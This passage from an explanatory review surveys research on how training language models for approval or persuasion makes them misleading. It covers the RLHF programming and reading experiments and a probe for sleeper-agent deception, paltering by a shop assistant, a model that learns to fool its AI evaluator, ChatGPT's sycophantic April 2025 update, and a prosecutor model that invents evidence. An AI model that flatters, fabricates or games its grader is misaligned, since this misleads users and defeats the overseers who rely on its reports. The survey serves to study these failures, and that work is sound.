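To make the probe, they recorded the model's activations for a short exchange in which someone asks whether it is a helpful AI, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". The difference between the two sets of activations gives a direction, and a new program is rated more suspicious the further its activations lie in that direction. This method scored 99.3% on AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen flawed program is rated more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing would score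 50%.

Wen and colleagues tried to strengthen the method by training a small neural network on the activations, and reported the best result from many settings. The network still detected the sleeper agent's flawed programs, but on their own RLHF-trained model it did little better than chance.

"Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" concludes that misleading behaviour that emerges on its own can differ inherently from behaviour that researchers plant. A likely explanation is that a sleeper agent has a trigger that switches it between two modes, which leaves a clear trace in the activations. RLHF created no such switch. The policy may produce wrong programs in much the same way as right ones, and a 7-billion-parameter model may have no internal representation of which programs are wrong, so a probe would have nothing to detect. A larger model that does represent its own mistakes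 might be easier to catch, so the probe's failure is stronger evidence against testing detectors on planted deception than against probes in general.

### What the reward model could not see

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) present the most serious challenge to these results in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They had meant to build on the experiment, but when they reran it, the models they trained on the reading task chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

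The explanation is in the code, which gave the reward models for the reading task the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but never the passage, so they could not tell a true argument from a false but plausible one. The policy saw only about the first 482 tokens of a passage, roughly a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages, and it judged that 88.6% of the shortened ones in the training set lacked the information needed to answer. A policy trained this way can hardly learn to answer correctly, so its main way to raise its reward is to argue more persuasively.

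Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model and gave both the policy and the reward model the full passage. They switched to Llama 3.1 8B, which could take the longer inputs, had it reason before answering, and marked which of its quotations were genuine. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. When they shortened the passage as before but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text explains most of the difference in accuracy, but the newer model or the new prompts must also have had some effect.

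In a reply printed with the LessWrong version of the critique, the original experimenters defended the design. They said they had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document, and pointed out that common training software also shortens inputs. They also said they had neither instructed the model to deceive nor explicitly rewarded deception. They now described the experiment as a "model organism", a set-up built to study a problem under controlled conditions, and accepted that people might disagree about where to draw the line between intended and unintended behaviour.

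The critics have the stronger case about the word "standard", because the paper presented its training as a standard RLHF pipeline and mentioned neither the cuts nor the missing passage. A commenter on the same LessWrong post concluded that the result now supports only the much weaker claim that RLHF with bugs might produce a misleading model.

That may go slightly too far, because the evaluators did have the passages and the trained model still misled them more often. The reading experiment is good evidence that training on approval produces persuasion when neither the policy nor its grader can establish the truth. This can also happen without a bug, such as when a labeller has to judge a summary of a long report they haven't read.

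The new experiment had no human evaluators, so it doesn't show whether the remaining wrong answers became more convincing. A model can become more accurate and more persuasive at the same time. Suppose the false acceptance rate had still risen from 46.7% to 70.2%. Before training, with 51% of answers wrong, evaluators would have accepted a wrong answer in 24% of all cases. After training, with 28% wrong, they would have done so in 20%. They would have accepted fewer wrong answers in total while catching a smaller share of them.

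Programming is now the stronger of the two cases because its training reward came from real tests. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs, but Chandna and colleagues write that they would be "somewhat surprised" if the cuts explained most of the effect in this task. The programming case's weakness is its small number of evaluators. The increase in their error rates only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.049).

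The time limits also affect how far the results apply. With an hour per question, people would presumably have caught more errors, but Wen and colleagues note that much of the public feedback companies use comes from untrained users who spend about a minute on a comparison. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for user feedback has misled people in released products, and ChatGPT's flattering update of April 2025 is a related example. They question how often this happens when developers train on the judgements of hired annotators.

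### Misleading language in a simulated shop

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a case in which the model did have the facts. Their title comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who defined bullshit as speech produced without caring whether it is true. In their main test, Marketplace, an AI shopping assistant helps a customer choose between three products. The assistant has a list of the products' features, but the customer can see only the prices.

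They tested Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. For the cheapest product, they varied whether the feature the customer wanted was listed as present, listed as missing, or not mentioned. When the feature was listed as missing, Llama-3-8b claimed that the product had it 11.8% of the time before RLHF and 67.9% afterwards. When the feature was not mentioned, the figure rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. Llama-2-7b changed in much the same way.

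The objection about shortened passages doesn't apply here, since the assistant had been told that the feature was missing. Liang and colleagues also asked the models directly whether each product had the feature, and used the probability of a "yes" to measure the model's belief. After RLHF, the models' statements to customers followed this measure much less closely. The researchers interpret this more as a loss of commitment to reporting the truth than as confusion about it, though they acknowledge that these probabilities may not fully capture what a model knows.

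Counts of four kinds of misleading language also rose in Marketplace and in two other sets of prompts, BullshitEval and Political Neutrality. BullshitEval covers 100 assistant roles, such as car salesperson or financial adviser, and Political Neutrality covers political opinions and conspiracy theories.

| Kind | Meaning | Marketplace | BullshitEval | Political Neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | Fluent, appealing wording without substance | +39.8% | +9.4% | +6.1% |
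| Paltering | True statements that mislead by omission | +57.8% | +7.9% | +4.1% |
| Weasel words | Vague qualifiers that avoid a firm claim | +26.8% | +9.9% | +9.8% |
| Unverified claims | Confident assertions without evidence | +55.6% | +9.4% | +4.2% |

User satisfaction, the proxy, rose at the same time. After RLHF, more than 80% of the Marketplace replies received the top rating of 5, which Liang and colleagues report as a 48% increase. They don't specify whether the "evaluators" were people or AI models, so these ratings are weaker evidence about human approval than the verdicts in the 2024 experiment.

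One example of paltering involves a customer who wants the cheapest vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter. Two of the three models listed have one and cost $302 and $363. The third costs $268, but the list doesn't specify its filter. Before RLHF, the assistant recommended the $302 model. Afterwards, it recommended the $268 model as the cheapest that "may meet your requirement" and praised its price. The customer would probably be pleased with this reply at first, but the vacuum might not have the filter they need.

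Liang and colleagues estimated how much each of the four kinds of language hurt customers' purchases. After RLHF, the estimated harm from paltering nearly doubled, making it the most damaging, while weasel words no longer had a measurable effect. These estimates are correlations, and an assistant may palter most when the shop has nothing suitable to offer, in which case customers would buy badly whatever the assistant said.

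An AI model, o3-mini, judged which kinds of language each reply contained. To check its judgments, Liang and colleagues recruited 1,200 people to assess replies from 30 scenarios, with ten people judging each combination of reply and category. The people hardly agreed with one another, scoring from 0.03 for weasel words to 0.18 for empty rhetoric and unverified claims, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. o3-mini matched the majority verdict 90% of the time on unverified claims but only 70% on paltering and empty rhetoric. It matched every majority verdict only in the easy cases, where at least 80% of the people agreed.

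In a second study, 300 people saw the judge's reasoning before answering, and 89% to 96% of their responses agreed with it. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that seeing the reasoning probably influenced the answers. The counts of misleading language are therefore much less reliable than the counts of false claims about product features, which the experimenters could check against a list.

### Evidence from newer models

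No one appears to have repeated the 2024 human evaluation on a model from 2025 or 2026. Current models are far more capable than those with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the effect could be weaker or stronger in them. A model that is usually right can more often win approval by being correct rather than persuasive, but its remaining mistakes may be harder for people to find.

The closest recent result uses an AI evaluator. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model's reward depends on an evaluator's answers to questions about its solutions, such as whether a solution is correct. Accuracy on reasoning problems improved at first, then levelled off. When training continued far beyond that point, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to make the evaluator answer "Yes" to wrong solutions.

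Giving the evaluator the known answers to either 1% or 10% of the prompts prevented the collapse. Stopping training when accuracy on separate problems levelled off also prevented it, but according to *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, this leaves the evaluator as easy to fool as before.

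## ChatGPT's April 2025 update: when user ratings rewarded flattery

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. Three days later, the company began to withdraw the update because it had made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In the RLHF experiments, the researchers could tell when approval was misplaced because they knew which answers were correct. ChatGPT's users often ask for advice or opinions, which have no known correct answer to check against.

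OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, posted on April 29, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), posted on May 2, gave a more detailed account of the training and the decision to release the update. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), later added employees' accounts, drawn from interviews with more than 40 current and former staff.

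When a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". More worryingly, when a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, ChatGPT supplied them, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

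### How user feedback entered the reward

OpenAI trains its updates partly with reinforcement learning. The reward combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave), and whether users like it. The weight of each signal affects what the model learns.

The April update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

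Giving user feedback more weight in the reward can make a flattering answer outscore a candid one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while the flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If feedback makes up 20% of the reward, the candid answer earns more, 0.74 to 0.66. If it makes up 40%, the flattering answer earns more, 0.72 to 0.68. The order reverses once feedback exceeds one third of the reward.

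The new signal was reasonable to try because, as OpenAI pointed out, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret, since people may click it because an answer solved their problem or because it praised them.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Neither post describes retraining the model without the new signal to see whether the flattery disappeared. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams that investigated the failure reached much the same conclusion, that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

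### The decision to release it

OpenAI's engineers had made many candidate versions of the update and kept the few that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. These offline evaluations use fixed sets of prompts to test abilities such as mathematics and coding, along with chat performance and personality. The April update generally did well on them, including on behaviour.

Only OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch by themselves, and they mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI also had tests for problems such as hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to stop a release. Its release process included no test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec discouraged it and its researchers were studying related problems. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022.

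The next evidence came from an A/B test, in which a small number of users try a new version and OpenAI compares their reactions with those of other users. It looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. Staff called the winning version HH. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

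OpenAI also asks experienced staff to talk to each new model, in what it calls "vibe checks". Some of them said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI, these testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. But a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found that HH felt off, was too eager to prolong conversations and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts may be accurate, since a chat channel is not a formal objection, but the employees' version makes the warning harder to dismiss as a matter of taste.

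The update had good test results, but a few experts had misgivings. OpenAI released it because the users who tried it had responded well, and later described this decision as "the wrong call". Commercial considerations may have contributed, since by April 2025 the share of people who returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure inside the company.

The A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy because it partly measured thumbs-up clicks, which training had already rewarded. The same error could therefore raise both the training reward and the test score. The offline evaluations didn't share that error, but they didn't measure sycophancy either. Only the staff testers could notice it, because they judged the model's manner against the Model Spec rather than by whether they enjoyed its answers.

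The metrics that outweighed the testers' concerns were also largely subjective, since a thumbs-up rate counts people's opinions. In this case, the informal judgement of experts was more reliable than the metrics. In the RLHF programming experiment, tests were more reliable than human judgement, because evaluators approved faulty programs that failed a full set of tests. One correct warning also does not establish that vibe checks are dependable. Judging their reliability would require knowing how often testers had similar misgivings about updates that turned out to be harmless, which OpenAI has not published.

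After the release, OpenAI monitored early use for two days. By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear, and late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. According to Fortune, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on Tuesday that the rollback was complete for free users and would reach paying users later.

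OpenAI rolled back to a version from late March, known internally as GG, that was also sycophantic. GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had called "too sycophant-y and annoying". The company kept GG to preserve its improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

### Why people give flattery high ratings

The incident alone can't show that flattery caused the good ratings, because the update changed several things at once. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this more directly. The October 2025 preprint reported two experiments with 1,604 people, and the version published in *Science* the following March added a third, bringing the total to 2,405 people.

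Researchers tested 11 AI models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the writer to be at fault in every post, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases on average.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined being the person in one of four such disputes and read an AI-written reply that either affirmed their behaviour or agreed with the forum that they were wrong. In one of these experiments, the researchers also varied whether they attributed the reply to an AI or to a person. In the third experiment, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their actions either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified.

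The table shows how much higher or lower the average ratings were with the affirming version. Trust was rated from 0 to 7, and everything else from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute, AI or human source (801) | Live chat about a real conflict (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
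| Trust in its capability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

In the live chat, rated quality was about 9% higher and likelihood of returning about 13% higher. These are modest differences between individual ratings, but a training algorithm that processes a very large number of ratings can exploit a small average advantage, which would also show up as an improvement in an A/B test.

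Participants often described the affirming model as "objective" or "fair". According to the preprint, they mentioned objectivity about as often as people who talked to the critical model. This may help explain the ratings, because someone who mistakes flattery for impartial assessment can reward it while sincerely trying to reward good advice. Attributing the reply to an AI lowered its ratings but did not significantly reduce its effect on people's judgements.

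The main weakness of these experiments is that they compared the affirming model with one that condemned the participant's behaviour, so part of the gap may reflect a dislike of condemnation. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and explain that people often took neutral replies as implicit approval. In the live chat, nobody outside the conflict knew who had been right, so a participant who became more confident was not necessarily more mistaken.

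A later experiment, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), did include a neutral option. In it, 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then chose the one they would most want to continue talking to. The sycophantic assistant was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice, and a single preference score can't separate those reasons.

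More flattery doesn't always earn higher ratings. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: a baseline with no special instructions, one told to put accuracy before agreement, and two told to be sycophantic to different degrees. They assigned each of 200 people to discuss three policy issues, such as a four-day working week, with one version.

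Separately, they measured how often each version ended up with the right answer to a factual question after a simulated user had repeatedly argued for a wrong one. The accuracy-first version did so 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6% and the most sycophantic version 8.7%. But on five-point scales, participants rated the accuracy-first version 0.78 points lower than the baseline for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. They didn't rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the baseline.

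This suggests that making a model less agreeable than today's default lowers its ratings more than making it more agreeable raises them. But with only about 50 people per version, the experiment could have missed a small advantage for extra flattery that a large A/B test would detect. Naveed and Fain also note that their instructions changed the model's tone as well as how much it agreed, so people may have objected to how the accuracy-first version disagreed and not to the disagreement itself. If so, a more tactful model could be accurate without losing approval.

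### Measured sycophancy since the update

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on qualitative warnings even when A/B test results looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and long-term user satisfaction, and to let volunteers try some models before general release.

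GPT-5, released in August 2025, was the first big test of these changes. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which reports the model's safety tests, gives the main version of GPT-5 a sycophancy score of 0.052 on a fixed set of conversations, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). A version that reasons before answering scored 0.040. In early measurements on real traffic, sycophantic answers were 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

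OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward when training GPT-5, and it doesn't say whether the same grader produced the published results. If the same grader was used for both, the results can't reveal its flaws. The measurement on real traffic is more reassuring because it didn't depend on a fixed set of prompts, but it still needed some way to decide which answers were sycophantic.

Some users found the new model cold. In response, OpenAI announced that it had made the model "warmer and friendlier", with touches such as "Good question", and that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. The announcement is quoted in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on the company's forum. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by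 the end of the year. User approval can therefore shape a model through the company's product decisions even if it has little weight in the training reward.

The later figures are hard to compare with those for GPT-5. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports a 65–80% reduction in unsatisfactory responses, but this figure covers responses to users in mental or emotional distress. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August 2026 system card for ChatGPT's new default models, has no section on sycophancy. Its closest measure is a test for emotional reliance in long simulated conversations, where 96.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's messages complied with OpenAI's policy, compared with 98.9% for its predecessor. OpenAI considered the two results largely comparable.

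On self-harm, the same kind of test showed a statistically significant decline, from 96.7% to 90.1%. OpenAI released the model anyway, because its online experiments had found no increase in undesirable responses, and said it would investigate the discrepancy. The company had again relied on online results over conflicting offline ones. But these experiments measured bad responses and not only whether users were pleased, so their results are better evidence than the A/B results of April 2025.

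Evidence from outside OpenAI is mixed on whether models are becoming more sycophantic. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared how much various models agreed with and flattered users, and found no substantial increase over time. The Russian article *AI models no longer invent references but flatter more and more* (Gubailovsky, 2026) describes a Stanford study in which the tendency to agree with users had grown, along with two other known weaknesses. Nearly half of the weaknesses the study examined had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them.

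Sycophancy also varies widely by topic. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to look for it in conversations where people asked its model Claude for personal guidance. In results quoted by Willison in May 2026, the classifier found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

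## Models optimised to persuade

ChatGPT's flattery and the misleading arguments in the RLHF experiments were side effects of training for approval. But some developers want their models to persuade people, in order to sell products, win votes or raise money. They can measure persuasion fairly directly by counting purchases or by asking people what they believe before and after a conversation.

Goodhart's law applies when designers want a model to persuade people honestly but reward it only for changing their beliefs. A false claim then earns as much reward as an equally convincing true one, so recent experiments have tracked the accuracy of models' claims alongside their persuasive effect. The law does not apply to a campaigner who cares only about votes, because persuasion is then the goal rather than a proxy.

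### Political persuasion and accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest of these experiments. In three studies, 76,977 UK adults each talked to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, exchanged up to ten rounds of messages with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated the statement again. The persuasive effect is the difference between their average final rating and a control group's, in points on this scale.

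GPT-4o extracted 466,769 factual claims from the models' messages, and a version of GPT-4o with web search rated the accuracy of each claim from 0 to 100. Hackenburg and colleagues counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, and 81% of claims did. Two professional fact-checkers also assessed 198 messages, and their accuracy ratings correlated strongly with the AI's (0.84). All 198 messages came from one version of GPT-4o, so it is less certain that the AI rated other models' claims equally well.

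To make the models more persuasive, the researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the user's opinion. At each turn, they used best-of-n sampling to pick the highest-scoring of at least 12 replies.

Selecting replies with a reward model added 2.32 points to the 7.3-point persuasive effect that Hackenburg and colleagues estimated for two Llama models with only general chat training, an increase of about a third. It also cut the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points, or about one claim in every 45. The average gain in persuasion was only 0.63 points for commercial models such as GPT-4.5, possibly because their replies to the same message varied less, giving the reward model less variety to choose from.

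Other changes reduced accuracy far more. The most effective of eight prompts instructed the model to present many high-quality facts and evidence. It was 27% more persuasive than a prompt that only instructed the model to be as persuasive as possible. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was prompted to present facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one study and from 82% to 72% in another.

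OpenAI's own changes to GPT-4o had a similar effect. The March 2025 version was 3.50 points more persuasive than the version from August 2024, but its share of accurate claims was 12.53 percentage points lower.

The information prompt also increased the number of checkable claims GPT-4o made per conversation, from fewer than 10 to more than 25. At the measured accuracy rates, a user would have received roughly 16 accurate claims and 10 inaccurate ones, instead of 8 and 2, and had no easy way to tell which were accurate.

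Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations whose combination of model, prompt and training it predicted would be most persuasive. These conversations had a persuasive effect of 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4. In them, the models made 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of which were inaccurate, while the averages across the studies were 5.6 claims and 16.0%.

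Some of the change in opinion lasts. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained between 36% and 42% of the original effect.

Accuracy didn't always fall as persuasion rose. Among models with identical chat training, a tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a persuasive effect about 1.83 points higher, and the larger models were also reliably more accurate. The researchers also fine-tuned the Llama models to imitate 9,270 highly persuasive conversations. This raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 percentage points but had no significant effect on persuasion. Whether accuracy falls therefore depends on how developers make a model more persuasive.

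It also depends on whether their method works, and the evidence on that is inconsistent. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), an experiment with 835 Americans, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues found that fine-tuning on persuasive arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations. Further training on pairs of more and less persuasive arguments added almost nothing (0.03). Hackenburg and colleagues had found the reverse, with no gain from imitation and a clear gain from choosing between replies. But the experiments differed in several ways. The American participants read fixed texts instead of talking to a model, and the researchers had first trained the model on conspiracy websites to stop it refusing requests.

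### The advantage of saying more

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute much of the models' persuasiveness to the number of checkable claims they make. Each additional claim was associated with a 0.30-point increase in persuasion. This number accounted for 44% of the differences in persuasiveness between experimental conditions, and for 75% among commercial models. More psychological approaches were less effective, and models that appealed to the user's moral values or began by asking at length about the user's views did worse than models with no particular strategy.

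Later experiments compared AI with skilled human persuaders. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points, and recent models from several companies shifted them by 4.6 points more. In a separate experiment, AI was about three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for the charity Save the Children.

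The debaters took about 95 seconds to write replies of about 54 words, while the AI systems wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited an AI to about 51 words and made it wait about 92 seconds, it did no better than coached debaters. This suggests that the advantage comes from the amount of material rather than better rhetoric, but the researchers changed length and speed together, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the number of claims.

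The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Afterwards they made about 1.6 more checkable claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, that should add about half a point. Their measured improvement was 1.0 point, but the margin of error included both half a point and no improvement.

If longer messages with more claims are more persuasive, optimisation will tend to produce them, and users will have less time to check each claim.

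### Training on simulated audiences

Hackenburg and colleagues mostly selected among a model's replies in political conversations. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) instead trained the models themselves on the choices of simulated customers, voters and social media users. The title is their term for competitive success that a model achieves by behaving worse.

El and Zou had two models with about 8 billion parameters each, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles. They instructed the models to stay truthful. Each model wrote competing messages for each product, candidate or article. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 people with different biographies, who each commented on the messages and chose one. El and Zou fine-tuned each model to reproduce the message the majority chose.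 In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

The simulated audience saw the messages but not the product description, biography or article they were based on. It could therefore favour claims that sounded plausible without being able to check their accuracy against the source. The reward model in the RLHF reading experiment had a similar limitation because it never saw the passage.

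To measure the side effects, El and Zou had GPT-4o compare messages with their sources. The table shows the share of messages GPT-4o flagged before and after training with text feedback, and the relative change in brackets.

| Flagged behaviour | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91% → 1.27% (+39.6%) | 2.28% → 2.60% (+14.0%) |
| Populism in elections | 26.69% → 29.87% (+11.9%) | 23.02% → 24.97% (+8.5%) |
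| Disinformation in elections | 5.70% → 7.23% (+26.8%) | 5.08% → 6.41% (+26.2%) |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour on social media | 1.60% → 1.86% (+16.3%) | 0.98% → 1.37% (+39.8%) |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66% → 4.79% (+188.6%) | 7.78% → 5.53% (−28.9%) |

The best-known result is a 188.6% rise in disinformation, from about 17 posts in 1,000 to 48. This is a real deterioration, although more than 95% of the posts still passed the check. Some of the errors were small. For example, one article reported that a bombing had killed at least 78 people, and the trained model's post gave the number as 80.

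Llama's social media posts, by contrast, contained less disinformation after training. They also became more popular, winning 52.4% of comparisons with the original model's posts. Qwen and Llama had started with very different rates of disinformation, but both ended at about 5%. Training on audience choices may have pulled both models towards the same style of post, which was less accurate than Qwen's original style and more accurate than Llama's.

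A few of the increases are too small to rely on. El and Zou ran the GPT-4o check three times and averaged the results. For Llama's sales pitches, two of the three runs gave the same misrepresentation rate, 2.54%, before and after training, so the whole 14.0% increase comes from the other run.

The abstract also combines figures from different training runs. It pairs Llama's 4.9% gain in vote share with Qwen's 22.3% increase in disinformation and 12.5% increase in populist rhetoric. Qwen's vote share rose by 2.4% in that run, and Llama's disinformation rose by 26.2%. Vote share and disinformation still rise together when the figures are paired correctly, but the size of the gain doesn't predict the size of the harm very closely.

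El and Zou also tested whether success with simulated customers carried over to real people. They showed participants pairs of product descriptions, one written by Llama before training and one after. People preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to its 55.9% win rate with simulated customers. This is good evidence that training made the descriptions more persuasive to real people too.

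This result is much weaker evidence that false claims produced the gain in win rate. GPT-4o found misrepresentation in only 2.6% of the trained model's pitches. Even if all those pitches had won, they would have raised the overall win rate at most 1.3 percentage points above 50%. Unless GPT-4o missed most of the false claims, most of the gain must have come from legitimate improvements or from features the check did not cover.

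El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience whose members were described by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, without biographies. The models again became more successful. On average across models and training methods, misrepresentation rose by 18.0% and populism by 19.3%, in relative terms. Disinformation in elections did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell by 5.7%. El and Zou accept that these effects depend on how they specify the audience. They suggest that real users, unlike the simulated ones, could draw on outside knowledge and penalise invented facts.

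### Invented evidence at the Old Bailey

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, built a game in which false claims are easier to identify. Each game is based on a criminal trial held between 1674 and 1913 at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. One model plays the prosecutor and has a fixed list of evidence. Another plays a juror, who can't see the list. The prosecutor argues for conviction over three rounds, and after each round the juror states the probability that the defendant is guilty. A specific fact, such as a named witness or a document, counts as a fabrication if it is in neither the evidence nor the case description.

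Wei and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B as prosecutors on 1,121 games, using reinforcement learning, and kept 100 games for testing. Apart from a small bonus for using the correct format, the reward was

reward = juror's final probability of guilt − juror's starting probability.

The prompt told the prosecutor to be honest, but the reward did not depend on whether the evidence was real or invented, or on whether the defendant was guilty.

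The "stubborn" version of the juror started with a 10% probability of guilt. Before training, Qwen3-4B raised this to about 59% on average. After 100 training steps, it raised it to about 96%. Qwen3-8B improved from about 47% to the same 96%. Over the same period, the number of fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six.

In a case about a sailor's stolen bag of clothes, the trained model's argument to the juror included a handwritten note and a pub surveillance video, neither of which was in the evidence. All the trials in the collection took place in 1913 or earlier, before surveillance video existed. The argument also included the claim that the probability of guilt was now over 90%, a tactic that Wei and colleagues call belief coercion.

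Fabrication was more common when the juror was harder to convince. After training, it occurred in 73% of games with a neutral juror, who started at 50%, and in nearly all games with the stubborn one. It also spread to two tasks the models had not trained on, persuading a buyer to view a house and giving a patient nutrition advice. Qwen3-8B's fabricated claims more than doubled on these tasks.

The experiment's main weakness is the juror, which was told that the prosecutor might reveal only part of the evidence but that "the evidence they do reveal is always true". It therefore had little reason to doubt a surprise video. A person would probably have asked to see it. The game is a better model of situations where people trust the source or can't check its claims than of a real trial.

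Wei and colleagues also tested whether the prosecutor could tell that its claims were false. They collected fabricated claims from the start, middle and end of training, and asked the model from each stage whether each claim was true of the case. Fabrications from later in training were easier to recognise, but models with more training were worse at recognising any given set. Models also made more mistakes when asked during the trial than when asked separately. Some of the fabrications therefore seem to have been errors that the model failed to notice rather than deliberate deception.

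### Rules, penalties and fabrication detectors

The simplest remedy is to tell the model what it may not do. Wei and colleagues gave the prosecutor a list of 31 legitimate tactics and 11 forbidden ones, including fabrication, misrepresentation, threats and misstating the burden of proof. Before reinforcement learning, the list reduced forbidden tactics per game by 6.2% for Qwen3-4B and 13.8% for Qwen3-8B. Fine-tuning on 614 clean examples from a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, increased the reductions to 45.1% and 16.4%.

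These improvements faded once training rewarded belief alone, although the models that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini remained somewhat better than the others. Sometimes a model correctly listed the forbidden tactics in its reasoning and then used them in its argument. A rule in the prompt has no effect on the reward, so training can weaken the model's initial obedience to it.

Wei and colleagues changed the reward by subtracting 0.3 for each forbidden tactic that an AI judge found in a game. A detected tactic then increases the reward only if it raises the juror's belief by more than 0.3. The stubborn juror's belief can rise by at most 0.9, so the penalty for three detected tactics cancels the largest possible gain.

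| Training with the penalty (200 steps) | Forbidden tactics per game | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, list of rules only | −56.7% | +27.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, list of rules only | −55.3% | +26.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, rules and GPT-5.4-mini examples | −72.1% | +31.0% |
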